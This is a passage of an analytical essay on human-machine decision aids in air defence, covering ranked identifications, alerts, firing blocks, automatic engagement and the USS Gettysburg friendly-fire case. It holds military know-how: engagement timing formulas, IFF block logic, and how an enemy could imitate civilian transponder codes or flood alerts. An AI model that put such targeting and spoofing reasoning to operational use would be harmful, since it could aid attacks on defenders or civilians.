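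*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025), a presentation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes a compact version of this for pilots. It uses subjective logic, which splits the judgment on a hypothesis such as "this aircraft is an enemy" into belief, disbelief and ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. If there is no evidence, belief and disbelief are both 0 and ignorance is 1. If strong evidence points equally in both directions, belief and disbelief are 0.5 each and ignorance is 0. An ordinary probability could be 50% in both cases, but the pilot ought to react differently. It makes sense to look for evidence in the first case, while in the second it makes more sense to ask which sensor is wrong.

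The proposed interface shows these values for each sensor as well as overall. In one example, the overall belief is "enemy" even though some of the sensor evidence supports "neutral". The pilot can decide which sensors to rely on or try to learn more. In the spoofing case, a pilot could treat the transponder as unreliable, which would turn most of its support for "civilian" into ignorance. That seems to describe the situation better than treating the reply as firm evidence in either direction.

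Couch and Miller want the pilot in the loop for the final identification but only on the loop for the sensors, the fusion of their data and the recommendation. They acknowledge that AI can't speed up a decision while a human is in the loop for it. Their paper presents a design and reports no trial, so it is unclear whether a pilot in a fight could read three values per sensor or would just look at the overall verdict.

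### What the Navy built after Vincennes

The US Navy tested a related design. After the Vincennes shootdown, it began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), whose main product was an experimental display for a warship's captain and tactical action officer, the two people who decide how to respond to a possible threat. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced teams using the existing displays in simulated missions confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario, regardless of new information.

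The new display combined several of the forms described above. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes one panel that labelled the selected track as a threat or non-threat and another that ranked all the tracks by how urgently they needed attention. A graph showed the selected aircraft's height and range over time. A "response manager" showed each planned action as a bar covering the distances at which it would be useful. The "basis for assessment" panel came closest to a true ranking of explanations. It listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment, along with the assumptions needed to accept it. For example, a captain might notice that regarding an aircraft as a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

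Hutchins and colleagues distinguish between "command" displays, which tell the user what to do, and "status" displays, which give the reasons. They wanted mostly status displays, arguing that an officer who is told only to engage has to work out the reasons before acting. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage, so the system showed the data on request.

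Eight expert teams took part in the main experiment. Each team completed four peacekeeping scenarios full of ambiguous aircraft, two with their normal displays and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

- At set times, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. Late in the scenario there was no real difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then.
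- Teams with the display were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats.
- They warned aircraft, or pointed a fire-control radar at them, about as often with the display as without it.
- They spent less time asking each other for basic sensor data.

This is decent evidence that the display helped officers notice the right aircraft sooner. It is weaker evidence that the display helped them identify aircraft, because the experiment scored attention, actions and conversation, and an officer can pick out an important track without knowing what it is. Morrison and colleagues expected better-informed teams to wait longer before provoking an aircraft, but the number of warnings doesn't show this. Some of their expert advisers said that a warning can be the wrong move near a crowded coast, so the number may not measure good judgment.

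The researchers also lacked the resources to test the panels separately, so they could not tell how much of the benefit came from ranking or from the lists of evidence. Observers noted that captains and tactical action officers looked most often at the top half of the screen, which held the current data, the height graph and the response manager. The evidence panel was in the bottom half. Officers rated it a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but they may not have that time in the last minute before a shot. The height graph, which needs no ranking, could alone account for much of the result. A panel that compared each aircraft with typical threats was unpopular, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

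Officers rated the system's usefulness at almost 6 out of 7 on average, but their approval is weak evidence that it worked. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested the second version against three goals. The system missed its targets for ease of use and 90% successful task completion but met its target for satisfaction, and every participant enjoyed working with it. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes a final experiment that would compare eight six-person teams that had the display and special training with eight teams that had neither. A difference between the groups would show that the combination works, but not how much the display adds to the training.

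Experienced users also considered the algorithm that ranked the most threatening tracks too simple, according to later research by Liebhaber and Feher. Their replacement copied how experienced personnel reason. It started with six clues, of which the aircraft's origin and its IFF reply carried the most weight, and used others only if something was unexpected. Its threat ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

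That is a respectable figure, but agreement with experts is an odd target for a system meant to correct them. In the same research, experts held on to their first guess. An algorithm that closely reproduces their ratings may also reproduce this habit, and an operator would then feel more certain on seeing a ranking that matches their own guess. A better test would compare the ranking with what the aircraft turned out to be.

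### A second opinion in the F-35 cockpit

A fighter has now flown with ranked identification, though only in a very short form. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flown an AI model on an F-35 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, in a demonstration called Project Overwatch. The company described it as the first time a tactical AI model had generated an independent combat identification on a pilot's display in flight.

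The model classified emitters, which are sources of radio or radar signals, such as aircraft or the radars of missile batteries on the ground. F-35s normally compare these signals with a stored library, which causes problems when an enemy radar does something new. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an example from patrols near Ukraine in 2022. A US Air Force colonel said that pilots knew from intelligence that a Russian-made SA-20 missile system was there, but the jet did not identify it, possibly because its radar was using a wartime mode that nobody had seen before.

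Overwatch was meant to address this kind of gap. Trimble reports in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* that the jet's fusion system received confusing inputs during the company-led event, and the company says the model resolved the ambiguities. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes to recognise a new class, and loaded it for the next flight. Collecting the data and getting the update back to the jet also take time, and Trevithick notes that the total is unknown.

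A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw the results of both the existing system and the new one, displayed in the same way. A disagreement between the two would show the pilot that at least one of them was wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because both systems work from the same aircraft's sensors, so a convincing decoy could fool them both. The matching labels would then seem to confirm a wrong identification.

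Lockheed Martin's announcement did not give the number of emitters, how often the model was right, how often it labelled a friendly emitter as hostile, or how it compared with the old system when the two differed. It also did not describe what a pilot should do when they differed, or whether the display included a level of confidence. It claimed that the model shortened the pilot's decision time, but gave no measurement. Army Recognition's *U.S. Tests AI Integration on F-35 Fighters to Enhance Targeting* points out that false positives can lead to friendly fire, and that it must still be possible to test and audit a rapidly retrained model and protect it against deception. The model can be retrained in minutes, but checking that it hasn't become worse at recognising the old emitters could take much longer.

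Even a perfect emitter classifier would not show which side an aircraft is on if both sides own the same radar. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) adds that good training data are scarce because countries hide what their aircraft can do. Overwatch shows that an AI identification can run on the jet and be displayed to the pilot, but the company has released nothing that would let outsiders check whether it improves pilots' decisions.

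### When the top option is usually right

Feldman and colleagues concede that a ranked list looks like the best way to keep a human in the loop. But they object that users will read it carefully only the first few times, then become a "rubber stamp" and just select the top option, especially under time pressure.

It can be sensible for an operator to read only the first item on a ranked list. Suppose that item is right for 98 aircraft out of 100 and reading the rest takes ten seconds each time. The operator would spend almost 17 minutes on 100 lists for a chance to catch two errors, and might not recognise them anyway. With a more accurate system, reading the rest would be even less worthwhile because it would take just as long and there would be fewer errors to catch.

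If an operator alone would be right about 90 aircraft in 100, accepting every suggestion from a system that is wrong about two is an improvement on average. But the operator then no longer provides a second check, which matters most when the system is wrong. The two errors are likely to involve unusual aircraft, such as a lost airliner or an enemy who has studied the system and knows how it tends to classify aircraft. Commanders may also take risks with the system because they think a person is checking it.

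St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, tested a similar objection using a successor to the TADMUS response manager. Sixteen US Navy officers looked at printed snapshots of eight aircraft, five probably commercial and three probably hostile, all behaving somewhat provocatively. They had up to 15 seconds to give an order. Every snapshot included a list of possible responses, which the instructions made clear were only suggestions. In one condition, the list was the same for every aircraft and ran from monitoring to preparing weapons. In another, the list depended on the type of aircraft, and a probable airliner came with only five defensive actions. A combined version showed the full list but coloured the more suitable actions differently.

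The list clearly affected the orders officers gave for the probable commercial aircraft, and they tended to choose actions that were on it. Officers with long experience followed it as much as the others did, and even a serving tactical action officer on a modern destroyer showed a strong effect. Their threat ratings for each aircraft did not shift in the same way, so the list seems to have influenced which actions they considered but not their judgment of what the aircraft was.

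This supports part of the objection, but through a different mechanism. The experiment was short and used still pictures, so the officers had no chance to learn that the list was usually right. They followed it from the start, apparently because it drew their attention to some actions and away from others. This influence was not necessarily harmful. A list of mild actions helps if the aircraft is an airliner, but if the aircraft is an attacker in disguise, it leaves out the actions that could save the ship.

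The combined version offers a partial remedy. It showed the full list and marked the recommended part only with colour, and officers behaved much as they did with the general list. Leaving options out affected them more than highlighting others. This suggests that designers who want to preserve the operator's judgment should keep the alternatives visible, even those the machine rates as unlikely. The result doesn't show whether people would keep reading them after a month of correct suggestions. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a model of human involvement from the US National Defense University, similarly warns that the way an AI frames a situation starts to shape perception before anyone deliberates, narrowing the options people consider.

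### Would known mentors help?

Feldman and colleagues propose that a small group of "mentors", whom the user would know personally, should train the system during the current deployment so that it learns the local rules of engagement. The system would keep a record tracing each ranking to the mentor behind it. Afterwards, engineers could feed what it had learned into the general model.

The idea has a precedent on ships with the Aegis combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate. Mentors would do something similar with examples instead of settings.

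Local training addresses a weakness of the Bayesian ranking. Someone who has watched the traffic in a strait for two months should have a better idea than a distant engineer of how many aircraft are hostile, which airways pass overhead and how often the enemy sends false codes. It also helps if users can trace a ranking to the person whose assumptions shaped it. A user who sees that "hostile" ranks first because a particular officer assumed widespread spoofing can ask that officer whether the assumption still holds, which isn't possible with an unattributed 65%.

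However, the proposal would probably not stop rubber-stamping. Users accept the top option because it is usually right, and good mentors would make it right more often. Knowing the mentor could easily increase users' trust, so they might check a ranking with a respected colleague's name even less carefully than one from an unknown machine. The air-defence adviser on Vincennes went wrong by trusting colleagues he knew.

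Mentors would also pass on their own expectations. If the whole crew expects an attack over a holiday weekend, the mentor training the system probably does too, and the system will then appear to confirm the crew's fears. Using mentors from several ships, or from outside the deployment, would reduce this risk, but those mentors would know less about local conditions and the user would be less likely to know them personally.

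Mentoring also has practical limits. At a base rate of 2%, a mentor who labels 500 tracks will see about ten hostile aircraft, and often nobody will find out whether the label was correct. Simulations can supply more examples, but only of attacks that somebody has imagined. The record of who trained what may also explain less of the model's behaviour than users expect. Feldman and colleagues themselves warn that adapting a large existing model to a new task changes only a small part of it, and that weaknesses in the rest would probably remain. A mentor could be responsible for the last few hundred examples while most of the model's behaviour comes from data that neither the mentor nor the user has seen.

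The technical side seems feasible, since engineers on Overwatch labelled new signals and retrained the model between flights. They were not mentors in the full sense, because the announcement doesn't indicate that the pilot knew them or could trace an identification to their work. Another project, COEUS, comes closer to testing the human side. According to its description on Inknowvation, a site that lists research awards, the project proposes to compare traditional human-machine teams with teams that train together, on tasks that include identifying aircraft near an air base. For the mentor proposal, the key result would be how often users reject a wrong first choice, and it would be a bad sign if only their trust increased.

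## The case for warnings

A ranked list appears for every aircraft, so operators can easily stop reading it. A warning appears only when the system finds signs that someone may be about to make a mistake. The rest of the time, operators work as before, with no verdict from the system to accept or reject.

The consequences of error are another reason to prefer warnings. A needless warning usually takes up a few seconds and some attention, while a needless shot can kill everyone on board an airliner. A classifier that is wrong about one aircraft in five would make a terrible lock, but it might still be useful for warnings as long as somebody checks the aircraft again before firing.

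Telling gun crews in advance that friendly aircraft will fly over is a poor substitute for warning them as they aim. The U.S. Naval Institute's *friend or foe* (1989) describes a night during the 1943 invasion of Sicily when more than 5,000 guns on shore and on ships opened fire at 144 low-flying American transports carrying 2,000 paratroopers. Some gunners also shot at objects descending by parachute, which they took for mines. The gunners destroyed 23 transports and badly damaged 37, even though senior commanders had made a major effort to prevent such a mistake. No one realised whose aircraft they were until one crashed near a US destroyer. A gunner who hears the message in the afternoon still has to connect it with the shapes overhead at night, and an alert at the moment of aiming makes that connection for the gunner.

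### Calling the aircraft

A call to the aircraft works only if the crew has a radio on the right frequency, is listening and realizes the call is meant for them. At least one of those conditions failed for Iran Air 655, whose crew never answered. The pilot also needs time to finish talking to a controller, reply and turn. The defender then has to judge whether the reply is true, since an attacker can claim to be an airliner. Turning away is more convincing than a spoken reply because it at least delays any attack.

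How strongly an unanswered call suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on whether the crew could hear it. In the ranking example, an aircraft with a civilian code had a 10% chance of being hostile. Suppose a hostile crew never answers a call. If 95% of other crews would hear the call and answer, silence raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile to 69%. If only 40% would, silence raises it to 16%. A captain who doesn't know which figure applies can't tell whether silence is strong evidence.

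An automated caller could make a pilot more likely to hear a radio warning and recognise who it is for. It could call on the frequency that local air traffic uses and include the aircraft's transponder code. It could also free the crew for other work and show the operator whether the pilot was likely to have heard.

### Alerting the operator

An alert to the operator has to be based on evidence that the operator has missed or dismissed, so it won't help if it draws on the same faulty reading that misled them. It also has to reach the person who decides to fire, and reach them before the shot.

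An alert is easier to judge when it comes with a reason. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches a submarine periscope display that provides one. When the software can't classify a vessel as military or civilian, a notice over the image prompts the user to help. Heat maps mark the parts of the image that support each classification. In the example, the vessel is a fishing boat whose harpoon has raised the score for "military", and a sailor who sees this can discount the harpoon. A version for aircraft could show "civilian code, climbing, inside airway" next to the track. The display is only a schematic, though, and a submarine crew watching a fishing boat may have more time to study a heat map than a crew that thinks a missile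 is coming.

Feldman and colleagues similarly require that any AI in a weapon system be able to indicate when its confidence is low, and that it not freeze. They also note that when an early-warning system reports an incoming attack, people feel powerful pressure to trust it and respond. An alert that the target may be friendly encourages them to wait instead. Operators on a ship under attack could get both alerts at once, and their own survival gives them a reason to act on the attack alarm.

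### How likely does a friend have to be?

Let *q* be the chance that the target is friendly or civilian. Let *D* be the harm from needlessly delaying a shot at an enemy, and *F* the harm from shooting a friend or civilian. Suppose the operator always holds fire after an alert, finds out what the target is, and then fires only if it is hostile.

With an alert, the only loss comes from delay when the target is in fact hostile, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*D*. Without an alert, the operator fires and the expected cost is *qF*. The alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − *q*)*D* < *qF*, which rearranges to

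*q* > *D* / (*D* + *F*).

If shooting a friend is twenty times as bad as a needless delay, then *D* = 1 and *F* = 20, and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The system should therefore warn even when it calculates a 94% probability that the target is an enemy.

*D* varies with the situation. Half a minute's delay may do almost no harm while an aircraft is 60 miles away, but it could lead to the loss of the ship if a missile is about to hit. In the worst case, delay lets the enemy through, and *D* becomes as large as *M*, the harm from a missed enemy in the earlier firing rule. The alert threshold is then *M* / (*M* + *F*). The alert then appears only when the firing rule already forbids shooting, so it adds no caution. The alert is useful when the operator still has time to check.

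A well-designed system would therefore raise its warning threshold as the target gets closer. But if an alert disappears at ten miles, the operator could think the system has ruled out a friend, when the only change is that waiting has become more dangerous.

### Why most of the alerts would be false

A 5% threshold means accepting up to about twenty false alerts for each real one. Suppose crews prepare to fire on 1,000 targets, ten of which are friendly. An alert system flags nine of the ten, but also flags 8% of the hostile targets.

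| | Friendly targets | Hostile targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 79 |
| No alert | 1 | 911 |

Of the 88 alerts, 79 (about 90%) are false, but the system is still well worth having. If a needless delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a mistaken shot as 20, the system reduces total harm from 200 units (ten mistaken shots) to 99 (one mistaken shot and 79 needless delays).

That saving depends on operators continuing to hold fire when alerted. Nine times out of ten, the alert delays a shot at a real enemy, probably during an attack. An operator has about a one-in-three chance of seeing ten false alerts in a row. If operators start to ignore alerts and act on only a quarter of them, the total cost rises back to about 175, which erases most of the saving.

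Reliability figures can hide this problem. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses data from an experiment in which people did a tracking task while checking for threats that four drones might have detected. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each trial. The alert system in the table is right about 920 of 1,000 targets, so it is 92% reliable by a simple count, but its users would still find that most of its alerts were wrong because friendly targets are so rare.

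Researchers distinguish *compliance*, how people respond when an alert appears, from *reliance*, how they respond when none does. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each. So after many false alerts, a crew may ignore a warning that a target could be friendly, yet still take the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

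Fatigue also changes where the threshold should be. Suppose each alert costs some attention, *a*, whether or not it is right, and operators act on a share *h* of alerts. The threshold then becomes

*q* > (*D* + *a*/*h*) / (*D* + *F*).

With *a* = 0.5 and the same *D* and *F* as before, the threshold is 7% if operators act on every alert and 14% if they act on one in four. Once operators start ignoring alerts, the system should issue fewer of them, even though it will then fail to flag some friendly aircraft.

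A graded alert, or "likelihood alarm", is meant to avoid that choice by showing how strong the evidence is. In the example, the system might give 15 strong alerts, five of them for friends, and 73 weak alerts, four of them for friends. Operators could stop and investigate after a strong alert, which is right a third of the time, and quickly check altitude and transponder code after a weak one. But four of the nine friends the system catches trigger only weak alerts, so operators who learn to ignore those will lose almost half the protection.

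The wording of the grades matters too. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tested confidence displays for analysts who decide which computer-security alarms to investigate. Decisions were worse than with the baseline display when the displayed confidence did not match the threshold for acting. The paper attributes this mainly to overconfidence and misuse of thresholds. Air-defence crews could easily make the same mistake. With *F* = 20, a 6% chance of a friend is high enough to justify a check, so "check before firing" would be a better label than "low", which encourages the operator to fire.

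### Blocking the shot

The stronger form of warning blocks the weapon until a person deliberately overrides it. This prevents an operator from firing because they overlooked the warning, which can happen with an ordinary alert.

US Navy cruisers apparently already have a block. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile shot, the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge, and the missile system won't fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply.

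A block should need more evidence than an alert because overriding it takes time. If that delay makes a false block five times as harmful as a false alert, the probability that the target is friendly at which the system should step in rises from about 5% for an alert to 20% for a block. Frequent false blocks would also teach crews to press the override as a routine part of firing.

Two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, want to build a similar refusal into weapons themselves. They call the idea MinAI, for minimally-just AI. A MinAI weapon would have only a simple suppressor that stops a human-ordered attack when it detects something on a short, hard-coded list. The list covers lawfully protected symbols and places, signs of surrender (including beacons), and people who are out of the fight. Because the list is narrow, the machine has less to interpret, and it wouldn't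 need an "ethical governor", software that weighs each attack against the rules of war. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott argues that fears of speculative AI have held back efforts to make existing weapons comply better with humanitarian law.

The best argument for this design is that the suppressor can only cancel shots, so its errors cannot cause an attack that no human ordered. Those errors can still get people killed, because the spared target may be an enemy about to fire.

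*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes a partial precedent, Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid that identifies people and objects on the battlefield that forces may not attack. One example is a vehicle driving through a town, where the danger to nearby people and buildings changes from moment to moment. An aircraft in flight usually has fewer bystanders around it, so identifying the target itself matters more.

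A protected target also has to be recognisable. Forces increasingly fire from long range, with nobody near enough to the target to see a red cross painted on a roof. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes an emblem that works across different frequencies, to protect medical units and wounded soldiers. An airliner's transponder already serves a similar purpose, though it doesn't carry the same protection against being ignored.

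### An enemy that imitates a friend

An enemy who knows what triggers a block can copy it. If a rule forbade firing on any aircraft that sends a civilian transponder code, every attacker would have a reason to send one. The laws of war forbid attackers to feign protected status, but defenders can't count on attackers to obey.

Imitation can also make crews stop trusting alerts, even if no attacker gets through. Writing about computer security, Feldman and colleagues warn that an adversary can flood a classifier with false positives while making real dangers harder to detect. An enemy could do the same to an air-defence crew by flying cheap drones that send civilian codes. After dozens of false "possible airliner" alerts, the crew might ignore one about a real airliner.

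The objection is strong against blocks that any transmitter can trigger, but much weaker when a block requires a valid encrypted reply. It makes sense to match the response to how hard the evidence is to forge. An encrypted Mode 5 reply could block the weapon, while a civilian transponder code would only prompt another check.

An override removes some of the remaining risk, since an operator who sees the supposed airliner release a missile can still fire. But it weakens the block in the cases that matter most, because a crew as sure of its target as the one on Vincennes would probably use the override.

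### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were in the Red Sea fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The two crew members of one jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed within about 100 feet of its target, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg also tracked another friendly jet but did not fire at it.

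The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The clock times for the main events below come from Air Force Times and appear to be in UTC.

| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | US forces launch planned strikes on Houthi targets |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link that shares positions and identities between ships and jets, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders send more jets to defend the ships |
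| As the jets return | A new watch takes over in Gettysburg's combat information centre; a helicopter landing reduces the ship's radar coverage |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at the two jets; a military lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly ("blue") tracks on a supposed cruise missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

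The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of faults, including out-of-date IFF returns, Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, and IFF data that did not match the network combining the ships' radar pictures. The crew had not properly reported these problems up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on watch did not know about the malfunction. They saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, even though "multiple data points" should have shown them that the aircraft were friendly.

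The crew also expected no more friendly aircraft. Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes, many of its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return, and observers on board believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead, which might have provided a second radar picture, was having radar trouble of its own.

Eyer gives more detail about the missed signs, but he wrote in early 2025, before the report came out, and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, at least one operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone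 on the carrier also said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

The investigation confirms that people tried to stop the shooting. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders realised what was happening too late to save the jet. The two shots were about a minute apart. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the finding that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the shot at the other jet.

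### Which warning could have broken the chain?

A call to the aircraft probably wouldn't have helped, because the crew had classified the jets as cruise missiles and would have seen no reason to radio them. Eyer also asks why the pilot was not in voice contact with the unit responsible for identifying returning aircraft, and suggests that the aircrew may have switched to landing frequencies. Calling the carrier to ask whether it had jets on approach would have been more useful.

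An alert based on IFF would have failed along with the IFF, and the firing block apparently failed too. If Eyer is right about how the block works, the ship sent the automatic challenge and no valid reply reached the missile system, so nothing stopped the launch. Engineers could reverse the default and block every shot while IFF is faulty, but that would make a cruiser easy to attack whenever its IFF failed, and Gettysburg had been defending the group against real missiles and drones that night.

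The most valuable warning would have been that the IFF was faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that before the challenge a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. If working IFF detects 98% of friendly jets, the chance of a friend after no reply falls to 2%, below the 5% alert threshold. If the faulty equipment detects only half of them, the chance after no reply is 33%, far above the threshold. The new watch did not know about the fault, so they treated the silence as stronger evidence against a friendly jet than it was.

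The easiest way to give that warning is in a sentence at the change of watch. A computer could help by tracking the share of known friendly aircraft that were replying and alerting the crew if it dropped. This would catch some intermittent faults that a power-on test would miss, but it would be less reliable when few known friendly aircraft were in view.

The friendly tracks that the lawyer saw suggest that a system comparing identities across a strike group could alert the shooter when one unit has marked a target as friendly and another has marked it as a missile. The system would not depend entirely on Gettysburg's own IFF, but it would need a working data link, and Link 16 had been unreliable. The lawyer noticed the tracks in the same minute as the first launch, so an alert based on them might have come too late for the jet that Gettysburg hit. It could still have helped the other crew,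 who escaped only because the missile missed.

The investigation found, however, that by then people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not intervene forcefully enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, poor cohesion and too little joint training as causes. One more message on a crowded circuit might have had as little effect as the others. A hold-fire signal from the carrier that blocked Gettysburg's missiles until the cruiser's captain overrode it would have been harder to miss, though a mistaken signal during a real attack could leave the ships undefended for several seconds.

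The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. Officers told TWZ that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers and that they had worked with industry to fix the software across the fleet.

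## The case for automatic lock

A warning helps only if the crew has time to act on it, and a crew facing a fast missile may need all of that time to shoot. An automatic lock saves some of it because the system has already classified the track and aimed the weapon by the time the operator looks. With automatic engagement, the system also fires without waiting for the operator.

### How many seconds a crew has

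An aircraft detected 60 km from a radar and flying straight towards it at 250 metres per second will arrive in 240 seconds. A low-flying missile can stay below the horizon until it is much closer. If the radar first detects it at 25 km and it flies at 300 metres per second, it will arrive in about 83 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of this on the decision, because the interceptor has to reach the target while it is still a safe distance away. Let *R* be the range at which the radar detects the target, *r* the range at which the interceptor must hit it, *v* the target's speed and *u* the interceptor's average speed. The latest useful moment to launch, counted from detection, is

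*t* = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *r* / *u*.

In this hypothetical case, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. It must hit the aircraft at 20 km, before the aircraft can release a weapon, and the missile at 5 km. The radar and launcher need a total of ten seconds to establish a track and respond to an order.

| | Aircraft | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it arrives | 240 s | 83 s |
| Latest useful launch | 140 s | 62 s |
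| Left for the crew's decision | 130 s | 52 s |

In two minutes, the crew may have time to call the aircraft and wait for an answer. Fifty-two seconds is enough for a quick look at height, speed and transponder replies, but only if the crew gives up any chance of a second shot. To keep that chance, if it takes five seconds to see whether the first interceptor has missed, the crew has to launch it 13 seconds earlier, which leaves 39 seconds to decide.

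When several missiles arrive at once, a crew that checks one track at a time has even less time for each, 13 seconds with four missiles and six and a half with eight. The crew has time to read a ranked list for ten seconds when one missile is on the screen, but not when there are eight. If missiles instead appear one every ten seconds and each check takes 15, the crew falls five seconds further behind with every missile and finishes the ninth check too late. A computer that needs one second per track would finish each check before the next missile appears.

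The harm a missed missile can do is another reason to fire quickly. Suppose a missile would kill 100 people in a camp, while a mistaken shot would kill the two crew members of a friendly jet. The firing rule given at the start then sets the threshold at 2/102, so it is worth firing if there is even a 2% chance that the track is a missile. A crew that waits until it is sure would lose far more people than it saves.

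John Hawley, a critic of how the US Army used automation, accepts this argument. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the steps for engaging a ballistic missile are too complex and too brief for a person to take part in each one. An attack by many missiles at once could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, or who trusted the system so little that they kept interrupting it.

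### From track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two people sit side by side at screens. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide* (2005) and Hawley describe roughly the following sequence:

1. The radar follows an object, and the computer calculates its height, speed and path.
2. The computer classifies the object as an aircraft or a type of missile, friendly or hostile, and predicts where a missile would land. It also sends an IFF question. The result appears on the screen as a symbol.
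3. If the track meets the criteria for an attack, the system prepares an engagement, with the radar locked on the target.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for an operator to approve the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. The interceptor flies out and steers with its own radar and guidance. An operator can still abort it in flight.

The classification step can also prevent shots. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. An operator who saw only heights and speeds could hardly have worked out the landing points in time.

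In automatic mode, the crew must finish checking a track before the system fires, so the usefulness of a veto depends on the delay before launch. A system that fires five seconds after classifying a track gives the crew five seconds to object, even when it could safely wait 39. Designers could make it wait until the last moment that still allows a second shot, which would add little risk against a single missile. Patriot crews learned to fire early instead. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army handled human performance on the system, quotes their motto as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

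### Deciding before the attack

If a crew won't have time to judge each track, it can decide beforehand which tracks the system may shoot at. A ship's review board prepares Aegis packages for this purpose before a deployment. According to Feldman and colleagues, these packages cover both semi-automated and fully automated behaviour.

For example, a captain far out at sea might activate a package that fires automatically at anything low, fast and heading for the ship. In a strait beneath an airway, the same captain might choose one that requires approval for every shot. These examples are hypothetical because the real settings aren't public. The officers still use their judgment, but they apply it to a whole class of tracks, days earlier, when no one is shooting at them. They can argue about the decision and ask how the system would classify a lost airliner.

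Automatic engagement is common in air defence. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx ship-defence gun among systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes the automated features of 28 air-defence systems.

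Such limits are safe only if no friendly aircraft could meet them. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space, where there is no friendly traffic, but Patriot works lower down, among fighters, transports and airliners. Its automatic mode was also "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", in Hawley's words, with few points at which operators could influence what it did. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

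### Three friendly jets in 2003

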